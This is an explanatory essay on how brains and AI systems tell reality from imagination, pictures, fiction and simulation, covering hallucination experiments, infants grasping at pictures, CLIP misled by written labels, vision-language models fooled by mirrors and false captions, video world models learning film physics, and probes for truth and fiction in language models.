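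A problem for this explanation is that images and tunes often come into people's heads unintentionally, so the brain has no command to predict them from. Yet people rarely mistake them for real, a point Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) make about imagery in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. Something other than self-prediction must distinguish them from perception.

### Teaching people to hear a tone that isn't there

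Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tested the role of priors, which are what people expect before the evidence comes in, by training participants to expect a tone with a checkerboard. Participants reported whether they heard a tone in background noise when a checkerboard flashed on a screen. At first, a barely audible tone usually came with the checkerboard. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the experimenters made the tone fainter or left it out more and more often. They counted any tone reported on a trial without one as a conditioned hallucination.

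Of the 59 participants, 15 had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a psychotic illness but didn't hear voices, 15 heard voices daily without any diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither. All four groups reported some tones that weren't there, but the voice-hearers, with or without a diagnosis, reported more of them and were more confident. They differed from the others only when the tone was absent or very faint, so they weren't just saying "yes" more often throughout. Brain areas that respond to tones were more active when people reported a tone that wasn't there than when they correctly reported silence, which suggests that they heard something rather than guessed.

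The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers. One of its parameters, $\nu$, is the weight of expectation relative to sensory evidence. A weighted average shows the idea:

$$\text{belief that a tone sounded}=\frac{\nu\times\text{expectation}+\text{evidence}}{\nu+1}$$

Suppose a person's expectation of a tone is 0.8 and the sound reaching their ears supports only 0.1 (both numbers are invented). If the two count equally ($\nu=1$), the belief is 0.45 and the person will probably say "no". If expectation counts three times as much ($\nu=3$), the belief is about 0.63 and the person will probably report a tone. The fitted values of $\nu$ were higher in voice-hearers, again regardless of diagnosis. People with a psychotic illness were slower than those without one to register that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing.

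Conditioned hallucinations were thus associated with hearing voices, whether or not it was part of an illness, while a short paracingulate sulcus was associated with hearing voices as part of an illness. The two measures probably reflect different weaknesses. The self-prediction explanation also explains little about the conditioned hallucinations, because the participants weren't producing the tone, even silently.

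The groups were small, but *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports that later studies have found stronger conditioned hallucinations in other samples, including people at high risk of psychosis. It is less clear what the effect means, because a high $\nu$ could reflect strong expectations or a habit of discounting the senses. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* treats both as possible causes of the same false conclusion. Researchers also disagree about which expectations matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) cites studies in which hallucination-prone people seemed to expect speech in any noise but were not especially influenced by what the experimenters had taught them.

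Powers and colleagues acknowledge that a readiness to say "yes" may come from poor reality monitoring. Their model attributes the difference between the groups to perception rather than to the later decision about what to report, but that conclusion depends on the model being right. A brief tone is also much simpler than a voice that speaks in sentences. Of the three explanations, overweighted expectation has the best experimental support, but mostly for very simple sounds.

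### Imagery strong enough to pass for sight

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why even a healthy brain has to distinguish imagination from perception. Someone deciding whether a couch will fit through the front door imagines turning it, which draws on what the brain has learned about how objects look from different angles. A separate system for imagination would need its own copy of that knowledge. A copy of the current image wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show how the couch would look when turned. It is more efficient to use the visual system to imagine the couch, but the brain then has to work out whether activity in that system comes from the eyes.

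In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures. One interpretation is that the brain discounts any signal that matches what a person is trying to imagine, much as it discounts the effects of the person's own movements.

Dijkstra and Fleming compared this reading with two others. If the brain keeps imagery and perception apart, then imagining stripes should make no difference to whether people notice real ones. If it discounts whatever matches the intention, people should call matching stripes real less often. The remaining possibility is that the brain adds the imagined signal $I$ to the perceived signal $P$ and judges the result real when the total passes a threshold $\theta$:

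$$I+P>\theta$$

In that case people should call matching stripes real more often, and their imagery should also seem more vivid when they do.

In an online experiment, 272 people imagined tilted stripes while watching flickering noise. On the last trial, without warning, real stripes faded in until they were just about visible. Each person could do only one such trial, because people who know that a real image may appear start looking for it. When the real stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, 41% of people judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25% when the tilts were at right angles. In the matching condition, people who judged the stripes real rated the vividness of their imagery at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had only imagined them.

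People might have rated the vividness of the real stripes by mistake, so the researchers ran the experiment on another 339 people without showing any stripes. Those who wrongly thought they had seen something real still reported more vivid imagery than the others (2.80 against 2.29). Both experiments support the threshold account, which can also explain Perky's result, since a picture may be so faint that it stays below the threshold even with imagery added. The account also predicts that people who called mismatched stripes real would report more vivid imagery. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant.

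In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues, 2025), people in a brain scanner imagined stripes and said whether real ones were present. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception. Changes in this activity from trial to trial predicted when people would confuse the two. The anterior insula, part of a frontal network, seems to turn this activity into a yes-or-no judgement.

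On this account, people could hallucinate because their imagery is too strong or because their threshold is too low. Dijkstra told Scientific American that faulty thresholds may be behind hallucinations in schizophrenia, but her experiments didn't test this. The scans also show only a correlation, so frontal areas could be driving the fusiform activity instead of reading it. Researchers would have to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to find out whether its activity makes things seem more real.

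Strength can't be the only cue because, as Dijkstra says, somebody who imagines a pink elephant probably won't think it is there, however vivid the image. *Imagery* (2026) traces this objection to Thomas Reid's criticism of David Hume, who had held that people take vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary. The visual system also contains more information than overall strength. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses recordings in which a decoder, a program much like a probe, could distinguish seen objects from imagined ones using only a few neurons in visual cortex. As with a probe, this doesn't show whether the brain uses the information. People don't seem to have much access to it. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) reports that when people mistake imagery for sight, their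 confidence doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Gershman's comparison with a generative adversarial network

*The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) uses an idea from machine learning to suggest how a brain might learn where to set such a threshold, or which other cues to use. A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces imitations of real data, such as photographs. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and imitation data and estimates how likely each item is to be real. Through training, the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart, and the generator gets better at producing imitations that the discriminator rates as real.

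In Gershman's version the discriminator judges pairs. Each pair combines sensory data $x$ with an interpretation $z$, such as brown water in a corridor and "the school has flooded". In a real pair the data come from the senses and the brain infers the interpretation. In a simulated pair the brain starts with the interpretation and generates the data. If $D(x,z)$ is the estimated probability that a pair is real, training solves

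$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x,z)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[\log(1-D(x,z))]$$

The discriminator $D$ adjusts itself to make this quantity large and the generator $G$ to make it small. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator satisfies

$$\frac{D(x,z)}{1-D(x,z)}=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x,z)}{p_{\text{simulated}}(x,z)}$$

These are the odds that the parent with the picture of the flooded corridor needed, starting from an even chance. A discriminator of this kind learns to make the inference that Johnson described. It could use Johnson's cues as well as strength, and unlike the parent, it would keep adjusting as the images improved. If the generator became perfect, the two probabilities would always be equal and no discriminator could do better than chance.

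Gershman's proposal would also explain why some things feel real. People feel that they see the wallpaper at the edge of their vision in full detail, although their eyes supply sharp detail only over an area about twice the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. They are just as sure that the wallpaper continues behind their heads, but don't feel that they see it there, so feeling that something is real isn't the same as being confident that it exists. Gershman suggests that people experience something as real when the discriminator accepts it, and that the discriminator accepts what the generator produces for the edge of vision but not for the area behind the head.

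He locates the discriminator in the medial prefrontal cortex, where other researchers have found activity during reality monitoring. He also argues that delusions need two faults: a generator that produces strange content and a discriminator that accepts it as real. In the Capgras delusion, people believe that an impostor has replaced somebody they know, possibly because a familiar face no longer produces the usual bodily response. Some patients with frontal damage also lack that response but do not form the delusion, so strange input alone is evidently not enough to cause it.

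Gershman calls his discussion "rampantly speculative", and nobody knows how neurons would carry out this kind of training. *A role for cortical interneurons as adversarial discriminators* (2023) puts the discriminator in a type of cell found throughout the cortex, so its location is also unsettled. Unlike a fixed-threshold account, Gershman's proposal predicts that a brain with a faulty discriminator would learn from its own imaginings as if they were observations, and its picture of the world would gradually get worse. He suggests looking for this in patients with schizophrenia or prefrontal damage by testing how well they learn the statistics of what they see.

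## Pictures and films taken for the things they show

When someone looks at a photograph of a cup, the light comes from outside, so the checks that separate perception from imagery correctly classify the experience as perception, even though no cup is there. People have to learn separately that a pictured object isn't present, and babies seem unsure about this for months.

In 1998 the psychologist Judy DeLoache and her colleagues reported that nine-month-olds touch and feel the objects in pictures, and even try to pick them up off the page. Babies in both the United States and the Ivory Coast did this. By 19 months, children pointed at the pictured objects instead.

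Infants of the younger babies' age can already tell objects from pictures, so the babies weren't simply fooled. In the experiment described in *A Picture You Can Handle*, both were under a clear plastic sheet, so they felt the same. Nine-month-olds rubbed and patted the two equally, but grasped and scratched more at the real objects. Grasping at pictures is less common than DeLoache's description might suggest. *To Grasp or Not to Grasp* (2012) reports that babies mostly rubbed or patted whatever page they got, even a blank one. They grasped more at realistic photographs than at outlines or blobs, but only 24% grasped at the photographs alone. DeLoache's group thought that babies were investigating what a picture is, which fits another experiment where babies lifted the picture and peeked underneath.

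Children eventually learn that a picture is both an object and a sign for another object. A photograph of a flooded school may be a dry piece of paper, but it stands for a building that was wet. By 18 months, children who have learned a new word from a picture take the word to refer to the real object rather than to the picture. Anyone who tries to define a value for an AI system by labelling video clips faces the same ambiguity, because each clip is both a recording and a sign for what it shows.

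### A face on the side of a bus

In 2018 a traffic camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo recorded Dong Mingzhu, who chairs a large air-conditioner manufacturer, as a jaywalker. It had picked up her face from an advertisement on a passing bus. Li reported in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* that the system put her picture on a huge street screen meant to shame offenders.

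The recogniser correctly matched Dong's face, which was on the crossing in a bus advertisement, but Dong was not there. The system apparently treated the location of a face as the location of its owner, which fails when the face is on a poster, a T-shirt or a bus. Buses are especially likely to cause this error because they drive over a crossing when pedestrians have a red light. A more accurate face matcher would only have made the system more confident in its error. The system needed a separate variable for whether a live person was there, a check that Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* calls liveness detection. The police deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the system, though Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018) found it unclear what they could have changed.

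Cars have made the same mistake. *EyeDAS* (Levy, Nassi and colleagues, 2022) describes a Tesla that kept braking for a picture of a person on a bus and another that stopped for a stop sign in a billboard advertisement. In the paper's tests on dashcam footage, seven object detectors mistook between 71% and 100% of the people, animals and vehicles pictured on billboards for real ones. Extra sensors don't necessarily help, because such cars treat an object as real if any one sensor detects it. That rule is reasonable because hitting a pedestrian is much worse than braking for a poster.

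To fix this, they compared frames taken 200 milliseconds apart. A real pedestrian's surroundings change as things move, and the camera's autofocus sharpens the pedestrian and the background at different times, whereas a printed figure and its printed background change together. At a threshold that accepted every real object, the method accepted only 2.4% of the billboard figures. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 42 such figures, so 2.4% would be one mistake. A moving picture on a digital billboard would presumably be harder to reject.

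### Written words and the objects they name

CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI announced in 2021, learned to match images with text. It turns each image or phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives similar embeddings to images and phrases that belong together. To label a photograph, it compares the photograph's embedding with those of the possible labels and picks the closest.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports units inside CLIP that respond to the same thing in almost any form. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, this abstraction explains much of CLIP's versatility, but it also lets handwriting in an image change the label CLIP gives it. In the best-known case, shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron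 previously known only from humans*, CLIP labelled an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

Some readers objected that this didn't show CLIP had mistaken the apple for an iPod, because it had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "an apple with a note on it". This is a good objection, and later work partly supports it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of CLIP models given photographs with the wrong word written on them. The probes could detect both the object and the word. Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. A few attention heads, components that move information around inside the model, added the word to the model's overall summary of the image. Switching them off raised accuracy on the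 mislabelled photographs by up to 22 percentage points and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary ones.

So CLIP represents both the apple and the word, but treats the word as evidence that the picture shows an iPod. Switching off the heads makes the model worse at reading, which stops the word from competing with the apple but doesn't teach the model that a note can name something absent. Different training can also reduce the problem. In *SCAM* (2025), one of OpenAI's CLIP models labelled 99% of images correctly without misleading words and 40% with them. Three models from SigLIP, a newer family that also links images and text, labelled 84% to 87% correctly with the misleading words.

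CLIP does somewhat better with toys and statues. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, collected about 1,200 images of real things and look-alikes in 16 categories. The look-alikes also included drawings and chance patterns that resemble animals. They had CLIP choose between phrases such as "a photo of a real elephant" and "an image of an object that looks like an elephant". The best pair of phrases gave 81% accuracy, compared with about 58% for always answering "look-alike".

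Then they looked for the distinction in the embeddings themselves. For each category $k$ they subtracted the average embedding of the real things from that of the look-alikes, and they averaged these differences over all $K$ categories except the one they were testing, $c$:

$$\hat d^{(-c)}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\left(\bar e_{\text{look-alike},k}-\bar e_{\text{real},k}\right)$$

An image whose embedding lay far enough in this direction counted as a look-alike. This gave 88% without any phrases and about 95% when combined with one. Both figures are slightly inflated because the researchers report the best settings they tried. Still, a direction learned from other categories worked on elephants, so CLIP must represent something fairly general about look-alikes that the word "real" doesn't fully capture. CLIP only receives pictures, so "real" here means that a picture shows an elephant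 rather than a toy one, not that an elephant is present.

### Mirrors, screens and false captions

Newer vision-language models take images and text and answer questions in words, so their answer can be "an apple with a note on it". They still have trouble working out where things are. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 1,011 images of scenes with mirrors, windows, water and screens. A reflection shows a real thing at the present moment, so it isn't a depiction, but like a depiction, it makes an object appear where it isn't.

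The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 40.1% of the questions right, compared with 85% to 91% for people and 14% for guessing. In one task, models answered three related questions about whether an object was visible directly, only in a reflection, or both ways. Gemini 3.8 Flash got all three right for 37% of objects. The researchers had already marked the reflective surfaces in the images, so failing to notice them can't explain the result. The models are improving, though. When asked which way to move to approach or see an object, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 40% of the time, compared with 11% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

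A depth camera pointed at a mirror measures the light's whole path, so it records a distance to a point behind the glass. When the researchers gave such measurements to the model Qwen3.5-9B, its accuracy on one task, judging whether a movement risked a collision, fell from 53% to 36%.

Writing can also still mislead these models, at least the smaller ones. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) put false captions on videos, such as one about cutting metal over footage of someone securing wooden beams, and asked questions with four possible answers. On one set of videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73% right despite the captions, the large Qwen3-VL-235B 50% and the small Qwen3-VL-8B 28%. On another set, which tests fine details of timing and movement, the small model got 12%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was following the captions. Captions are usually true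 and useful, but these questions were about what the footage showed.

People who grade such models also need to separate things from depictions. If a model describes "a sign that says no dogs", a program that searches for the word "dogs" may wrongly count the dogs as a hallucination. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) therefore has a separate "depictive" category for objects that appear only in a sign, picture or logo.

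Staged scenes and generated images are harder in principle to recognize than reflections or toys. A mirror usually has a frame and a toy may have visible seams, but a photograph of an actor lying in a real street may contain no visual clue that the accident is staged. Image generators can also improve until their images no longer contain recognizable mistakes. Telling whether a picture shows a real event then depends on information about where it came from, as with a realistic story that has lost its cover.

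### What films teach a video model about motion

A video model learns to predict or generate frames, and some developers hope to use such models as world models for robots. *From Tokens to States* uses $T$ for the transition that the model learns from footage. But footage also records what editors, animators and stunt coordinators did. In a film with 24 frames a second and a cut every four seconds, about one frame-to-frame transition in 96 is a cut that replaces everything in view. In some cartoons, characters who run off a cliff hang in the air until they look down.

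A world model can learn the wrong physics even from recordings of real events. If an editor slows a clip down by a factor of $k$, falling objects appear to accelerate at $g/k^2$, where $g$ is the true acceleration due to gravity, so at half speed gravity looks a quarter as strong.

A good predictor can partly sort this out by tracking the kind of footage, much as a text predictor tracks genre. Let $x_{\le t}$ be the frames so far and $s$ the kind of footage, such as a live camera, a film, a game or a cartoon. The best prediction is then

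$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_s P(s\mid x_{\le t})\,P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},s)$$

Cartoons do little to distort a model's predictions about real events, because their drawing style lets the model keep cartoon physics separate. A live-action stunt is harder to separate because it looks as much as possible like a real event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who jump from a high window run on unhurt in 90% of film clips and 20% of real ones. A model that can't tell which kind it is watching, and has seen equal numbers of each, should predict 55%, which matches its training data but is far too high for a real jump.

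Some developers filter their training footage. Nvidia said in 2025 that, for its Cosmos video models, it split videos at cuts and used a classifier to remove material such as game footage and animation, which could teach unrealistic dynamics. Google DeepMind, by contrast, trained its 2024 model Genie on recordings of two-dimensional platform games because it wanted the model to generate playable ones. Captions can also label a clip as a cartoon. Filters and captions are least likely to catch realistic effects, which the model can't distinguish from real footage either. Many companies publish little about their training footage, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is unreal. Training a model on its own predictions would add another kind of unreal footage.

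Realistic-looking video from a model can contain poor physics. In early 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed simple physical events twice each, gave eight video models the opening of each event, and compared the continuations with what really happened. They counted the agreement between the two real takes as a full score. The best model scored less than a third of that, and how realistic a model's videos looked had little to do with its score. Those models are now old, and their low scores may come from too little learning rather than from films in their training data. Finding out whether films are responsible would require training the same model with and without them.

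A 2024 experiment by Bingyi Kang and colleagues suggests how unreal footage could do harm. They trained video models on simulated moving shapes. In unfamiliar situations, the models tended to copy the closest training example instead of applying a general law, and colour mattered more than size, speed or shape in determining which example was closest. A model whose physics depends on appearance will handle cartoons well enough, but may apply film physics to a real street that looks like a film set.

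### Reaching for the cup

A cup and a good photograph of it can look identical to a camera that stays still. To tell them apart, an agent needs an action $a$ that leads to different observations $o$ in the two cases:

$$P(o\mid a,\text{cup})\neq P(o\mid a,\text{picture})$$

Grasping is such an action, since nobody can lift a depicted cup, and so is walking round to look at the side. On this argument, a system that only watches lacks the most useful cue to what is real. The babies' patting and peeking are consistent with this. The car that compares frames as the view changes gets some of the same benefit without touching anything. An extra sensor can't replace these checks if the same mirror misleads it.

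Touch may matter more for learning the difference than for recognizing it later. The babies in the plastic-sheet experiment couldn't feel either display, yet they treated them differently, perhaps because they had handled enough objects and pages to know what each looks like. CLIP never handled anything but could still separate many look-alikes from real things. It may have learned to do this from captions written by people who knew which was which. Interaction therefore isn't the only way to learn the distinction, though a system without it depends on people's labels.

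The argument is weaker for an AI agent that acts only through screens. Suppose it runs the town's sluice gates from a web page. It clicks "close", and the page shows the gate closing and the water level downstream falling. This rules out a photograph or an ordinary recording, which wouldn't have responded, but not a training simulator, which would have responded the same way. The agent can message an engineer to ask her to look at the gate, but her answer also arrives on the screen. Agreement between independent sources makes a simulation less likely, because somebody would have had to fake them all consistently. Clicking to find out is also usually riskier than reaching for a cup, because a real gate will close.

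## What language models encode about fact, fiction and possibility

A model trained only on text can learn that ice cools a drink and fire doesn't, even though it can't reach for the cup. If it can tell that an event breaks the laws of nature, it can at least conclude that the event isn't real. Lepori and colleagues looked for this ability in the activations of 11 open language models.

The sentences describe events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (chilling it with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). The last is inconceivable because "yesterday" isn't the sort of thing anyone could use. They come in pairs that differ by only a word or so, such as a cake baked inside a freezer and a cake baked inside a sigh.

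### A direction for impossible events

The researchers gave a model both sentences of a pair separately and recorded its activations at the last token, in one layer of the network. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of what the sentences share, such as the cake. The remainder reflects the difference in category but also accidents of wording, which tend to cancel out over many pairs. Let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the probable and impossible sentences in pair $i$, and $M_l(x)$ the activations at layer $l$. The modal difference vector for $N$ pairs is

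$$\bar v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(M_l(x_i^+)-M_l(x_i^-)\right)$$

Cohen and his colleagues used much the same subtraction to find a direction for toys and statues in CLIP.

To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each sentence's activations by the matching numbers in $\bar v$ and added the results. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one. In a simplified example with two activations, instead of the hundreds or thousands in a real layer, the ice sentence gives (3, 1) and the fire sentence (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). A cake in an oven gives (4, 3) and a cake in a freezer (2, 0), a difference of (2, 3). The average difference is $\bar v=(2,1)$. In a new pair, someone crosses a river in a boat in one sentence, with activations (2, 3), and in a teacup in the other, with activations (3, 0). The boat sentence scores $2\times2+1\times3=7$ and the teacup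 sentence $2\times3+1\times0=6$, so the boat sentence counts as the probable one. The method only ranks two sentences against each other, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Vectors from one set of sentences also worked on three other sets, which contained different kinds of fault. In one, somebody was about to be born with wings, and in another, a laptop bought a teacher. The laptop sentence has exactly the same words as its probable counterpart, so word counts can't distinguish the two.

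A model might not need a separate representation of plausibility, since it already assigns a probability to every token. The researchers therefore also classified the pairs by the total probability of each sentence. In models with at least two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability for every pair of categories. Sentence probability did especially badly when the absurd sentence contained a word that suited the topic. For example, "microscope" fits more naturally near "research" than "traveller" does, even though a traveller can fund scientific research and a microscope can't. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, the vectors separated even improbable events from impossible ones with roughly 85% accuracy.

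The vectors did worse in models with fewer than two billion parameters, where sentence probability sometimes beat them. Four of these six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so the difference may partly reflect older training rather than size.

The distinctions emerged in the same order as models grew larger, from earlier to later layers, and over the course of training in the one model whose training history the researchers examined. The first was between inconceivable events and all others, followed by probable versus impossible, probable versus improbable, and finally improbable versus impossible. Young children also have trouble with the last distinction. Text may give little help with it, because people seldom write about cooling drinks with snow, which is improbable, or with fire, which is impossible.

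The vectors also captured some of the disagreement between people. The researchers used a sentence's position along three of the vectors to predict what share of people would call the event possible. Everybody said a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% said five days was possible, and 5% said five years was. The predictions using vectors from the model Gemma-2-9B were 94%, 67% and 25%, while those using sentence probability stayed between 59% and 63%.

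There is some evidence that models use these directions. When the researchers added the vector for impossible events to Gemma-2-2B's activations, its completions of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from ordinary objects such as a spoon to a song, a video game and a snake. They call this evidence preliminary, and the results are uneven. A Llama model steered towards inconceivable events still described ordinary ones, such as people hitting balls with bats.

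### Possible but untrue

An impossible event can't be real, but most fictional events are possible. Nothing in a realistic novel breaks a law of nature, including the novelist's flooded school. A direction for plausibility would therefore place that flood next to the real one, and would rate a freak storm that really happened as less plausible than an invented ordinary day. Lepori and colleagues conclude that models represent the difference between real life and "mere fantasy". That description fits examples such as cakes in freezers, but their sentences came from neither stories nor news reports, so the experiments couldn't show whether a model separates stories from news.

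A closer test uses statements that are true only inside a story, such as "Peter Pan can fly." In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 statements about stories, half of them false within their story, along with similar sets about the real world, definitions and logic, and a set about ethics. They presented each statement about fiction or the world as a model's reply to a request for a fact, then trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B.

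A probe trained on facts about the real world also worked well on facts about stories, and vice versa. These probes detect something that "Peter Pan can fly" and "Paris is the capital of France" have in common. A developer who used one to check whether a model takes an event to be real would wrongly conclude that the model thinks Peter Pan really flew.

The activations also contain more specialised information. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of statement together, deleted the direction it had found, and repeated this until little shared information was left. If $u$ is a direction of length one and $r$ the activations, deleting it means replacing $r$ with

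$$r'=r-(r\cdot u)\,u$$

New probes could still tell right from wrong statements about fiction, but most of the directions they found were nearly useless for other kinds of statement. Models therefore encode truth in both general and specialised ways. In a smaller Llama model, pushing activations along most of the specialised directions slightly improved answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction slightly worsened them. Researchers may be able to read truth from the general direction without the model using it.

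Probes like these could be detecting only wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this for Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's truth probes by training classifiers on the wording alone. On most of the datasets, these classifiers do little better than guessing. After training on statements about cities, the wording-only classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations, while the probes scored 96% and 99% in two sizes of Llama 2. The exception is training on statements that one number is larger than another and testing on statements that it is smaller, which reverses the right answer. The wording-only classifier got all of these wrong, and the smaller model's probe got 93% wrong.

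*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly for facts a model can recall, and fail when judging a statement requires working something out. They also vary with the layer and with whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. These results would make sense if the probes partly detect whether a statement agrees with what the training text usually says about its subject. "Peter Pan can fly" agrees with that text as much as any fact about Paris does.

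A model could develop a direction like that just from learning to predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, because the reliability of the text so far helped it predict the rest. The same cue would help a model predict an accurate encyclopedia entry on Peter Pan as well as one on Paris.

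### Counting fiction as fact

The probes in Ying's study group fiction with fact unless trained to do otherwise. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model's judgements about real facts change when fiction is counted as true. They tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements came from existing fiction, such as one that puts SpongeBob's home town, Bikini Bottom, in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names the researchers generated, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. They gave one group of these names letter patterns like those of real statements and another group patterns like those of fiction.

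In one experiment they trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with the fictional or generated statements on the true side. The model's activations stay the same, so only the boundary moves, and some real facts may end up outside it. In another experiment they put 100 of the statements at the start of a prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. If $B_0$ is the set of real facts judged true before the change and $B$ the set judged true after it, the retraction rate is

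$$\rho=\frac{|B_0\setminus B|}{|B_0|}$$

The median rates in the prompting experiment were high:

| Statements counted as true | Real facts about cities retracted | Real word meanings retracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated, patterned on real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Generated, patterned on fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction, whether or not true in its story | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, true in its story only | 17% | 29% |

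With probes, the rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Most real facts evidently lie far enough inside the boundary that redrawing it hardly affects them. The probe results for fiction and generated content differed too little to mean much, so the evidence that familiar fiction is more stable comes mainly from the prompts.

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Models have been trained on plenty of text about Bikini Bottom, most of it obviously about a cartoon, so another sentence about the place doesn't affect where they locate Surat. Norminsk, however, could be a real town missing from the training text. The names' letter patterns don't explain the difference, because generated names patterned on fiction were at least as disruptive as the other generated names. The facts that models stopped treating as true were often ones they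 had probably learned only weakly, such as the meaning of "ptomaine", or ambiguous ones, such as whether Lima is in the United States (there is one in Ohio).

A hundred lines about places like Norminsk also make the prompt look like a different kind of text, perhaps a puzzle or a fantasy glossary, and a sensible reader might answer "neither" more often for that reason. The model would then stop treating some real facts as true because it had inferred a different genre, even if its information about cities was intact. The small effects in the probe experiment are consistent with this explanation, although those probes were never given activations from the altered prompts.

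### Words for facts, beliefs and forecasts

A model also has to express reality status in words. "Know" marks a claim as fact, "believe" marks it as somebody's view, and "may" and "must" mark it as a weaker or stronger inference. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) tested whether eight open models choose these words correctly.

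In some of the stories, a toy is in one of three boxes. It must be in the blue box if the text rules out the red and green ones, but it may be there if the text rules out only the red one. Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters chose correctly 80% to 95% of the time, while models with 7 or 8 billion did so 51% to 72% of the time. The weakest, Qwen2-7B, got both versions of a story right only 2.4% of the time. Random guessing would get both right about 25% of the time, so the model must have given the same answer to both versions nearly every time. All the models did better when the answer was "must" than when it was "may".

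In other stories, one character moved an object without another knowing. The models had to choose "know", "believe" or "doubt" for statements about where the object was and where the characters thought it was. The larger models scored 61% to 73%, and none got all eight statements right in more than 6% of stories. They were much better at reporting facts than beliefs. Because the stories were invented, a "fact" here is true only within the story, and a character's belief is nested one level deeper.

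These models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't give the same questions to people. Low scores on such tests can also come from a bias towards one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) asked 29 models what follows from statements with words like "probably" and "might", and found that most leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" whatever the inference.

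Facts about the world can also affect models' answers when they shouldn't. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests whether models can confirm that someone holds a belief the person has just stated. The correct answer doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. Yet with the word "believe", ten models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate when the belief was true. The gap was about 50 points for "am certain" and "vaguely remember", and for "seriously doubt" it reversed, to 14 points. This differs from the error Gerrig and Prentice found in readers, whose beliefs about the world were influenced by facts from stories.

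### One real world or one world per text

Researchers disagree about whether a language model represents the real world as special. On one view, the model has a single account of what is true and treats stories as departures from it, much as Cosmides and Tooby describe. On the other, it infers what is true in each text, and the world of news reports and encyclopedias is just one of many it can model.

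Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a reason to take the one-frame view seriously. Tracking truth is useful in many contexts, so training could well produce a representation of truth, as it seems to have done for colour and direction. They leave open whether training has done so. But a predictor also benefits from tracking what is true in fictional worlds such as Neverland, so usefulness for prediction doesn't settle the dispute.

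Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds set out the role-play view in *Nature* in 2023. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, so its assertions are the character's. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The model may therefore not have settled on an object, even though the character had one in mind.

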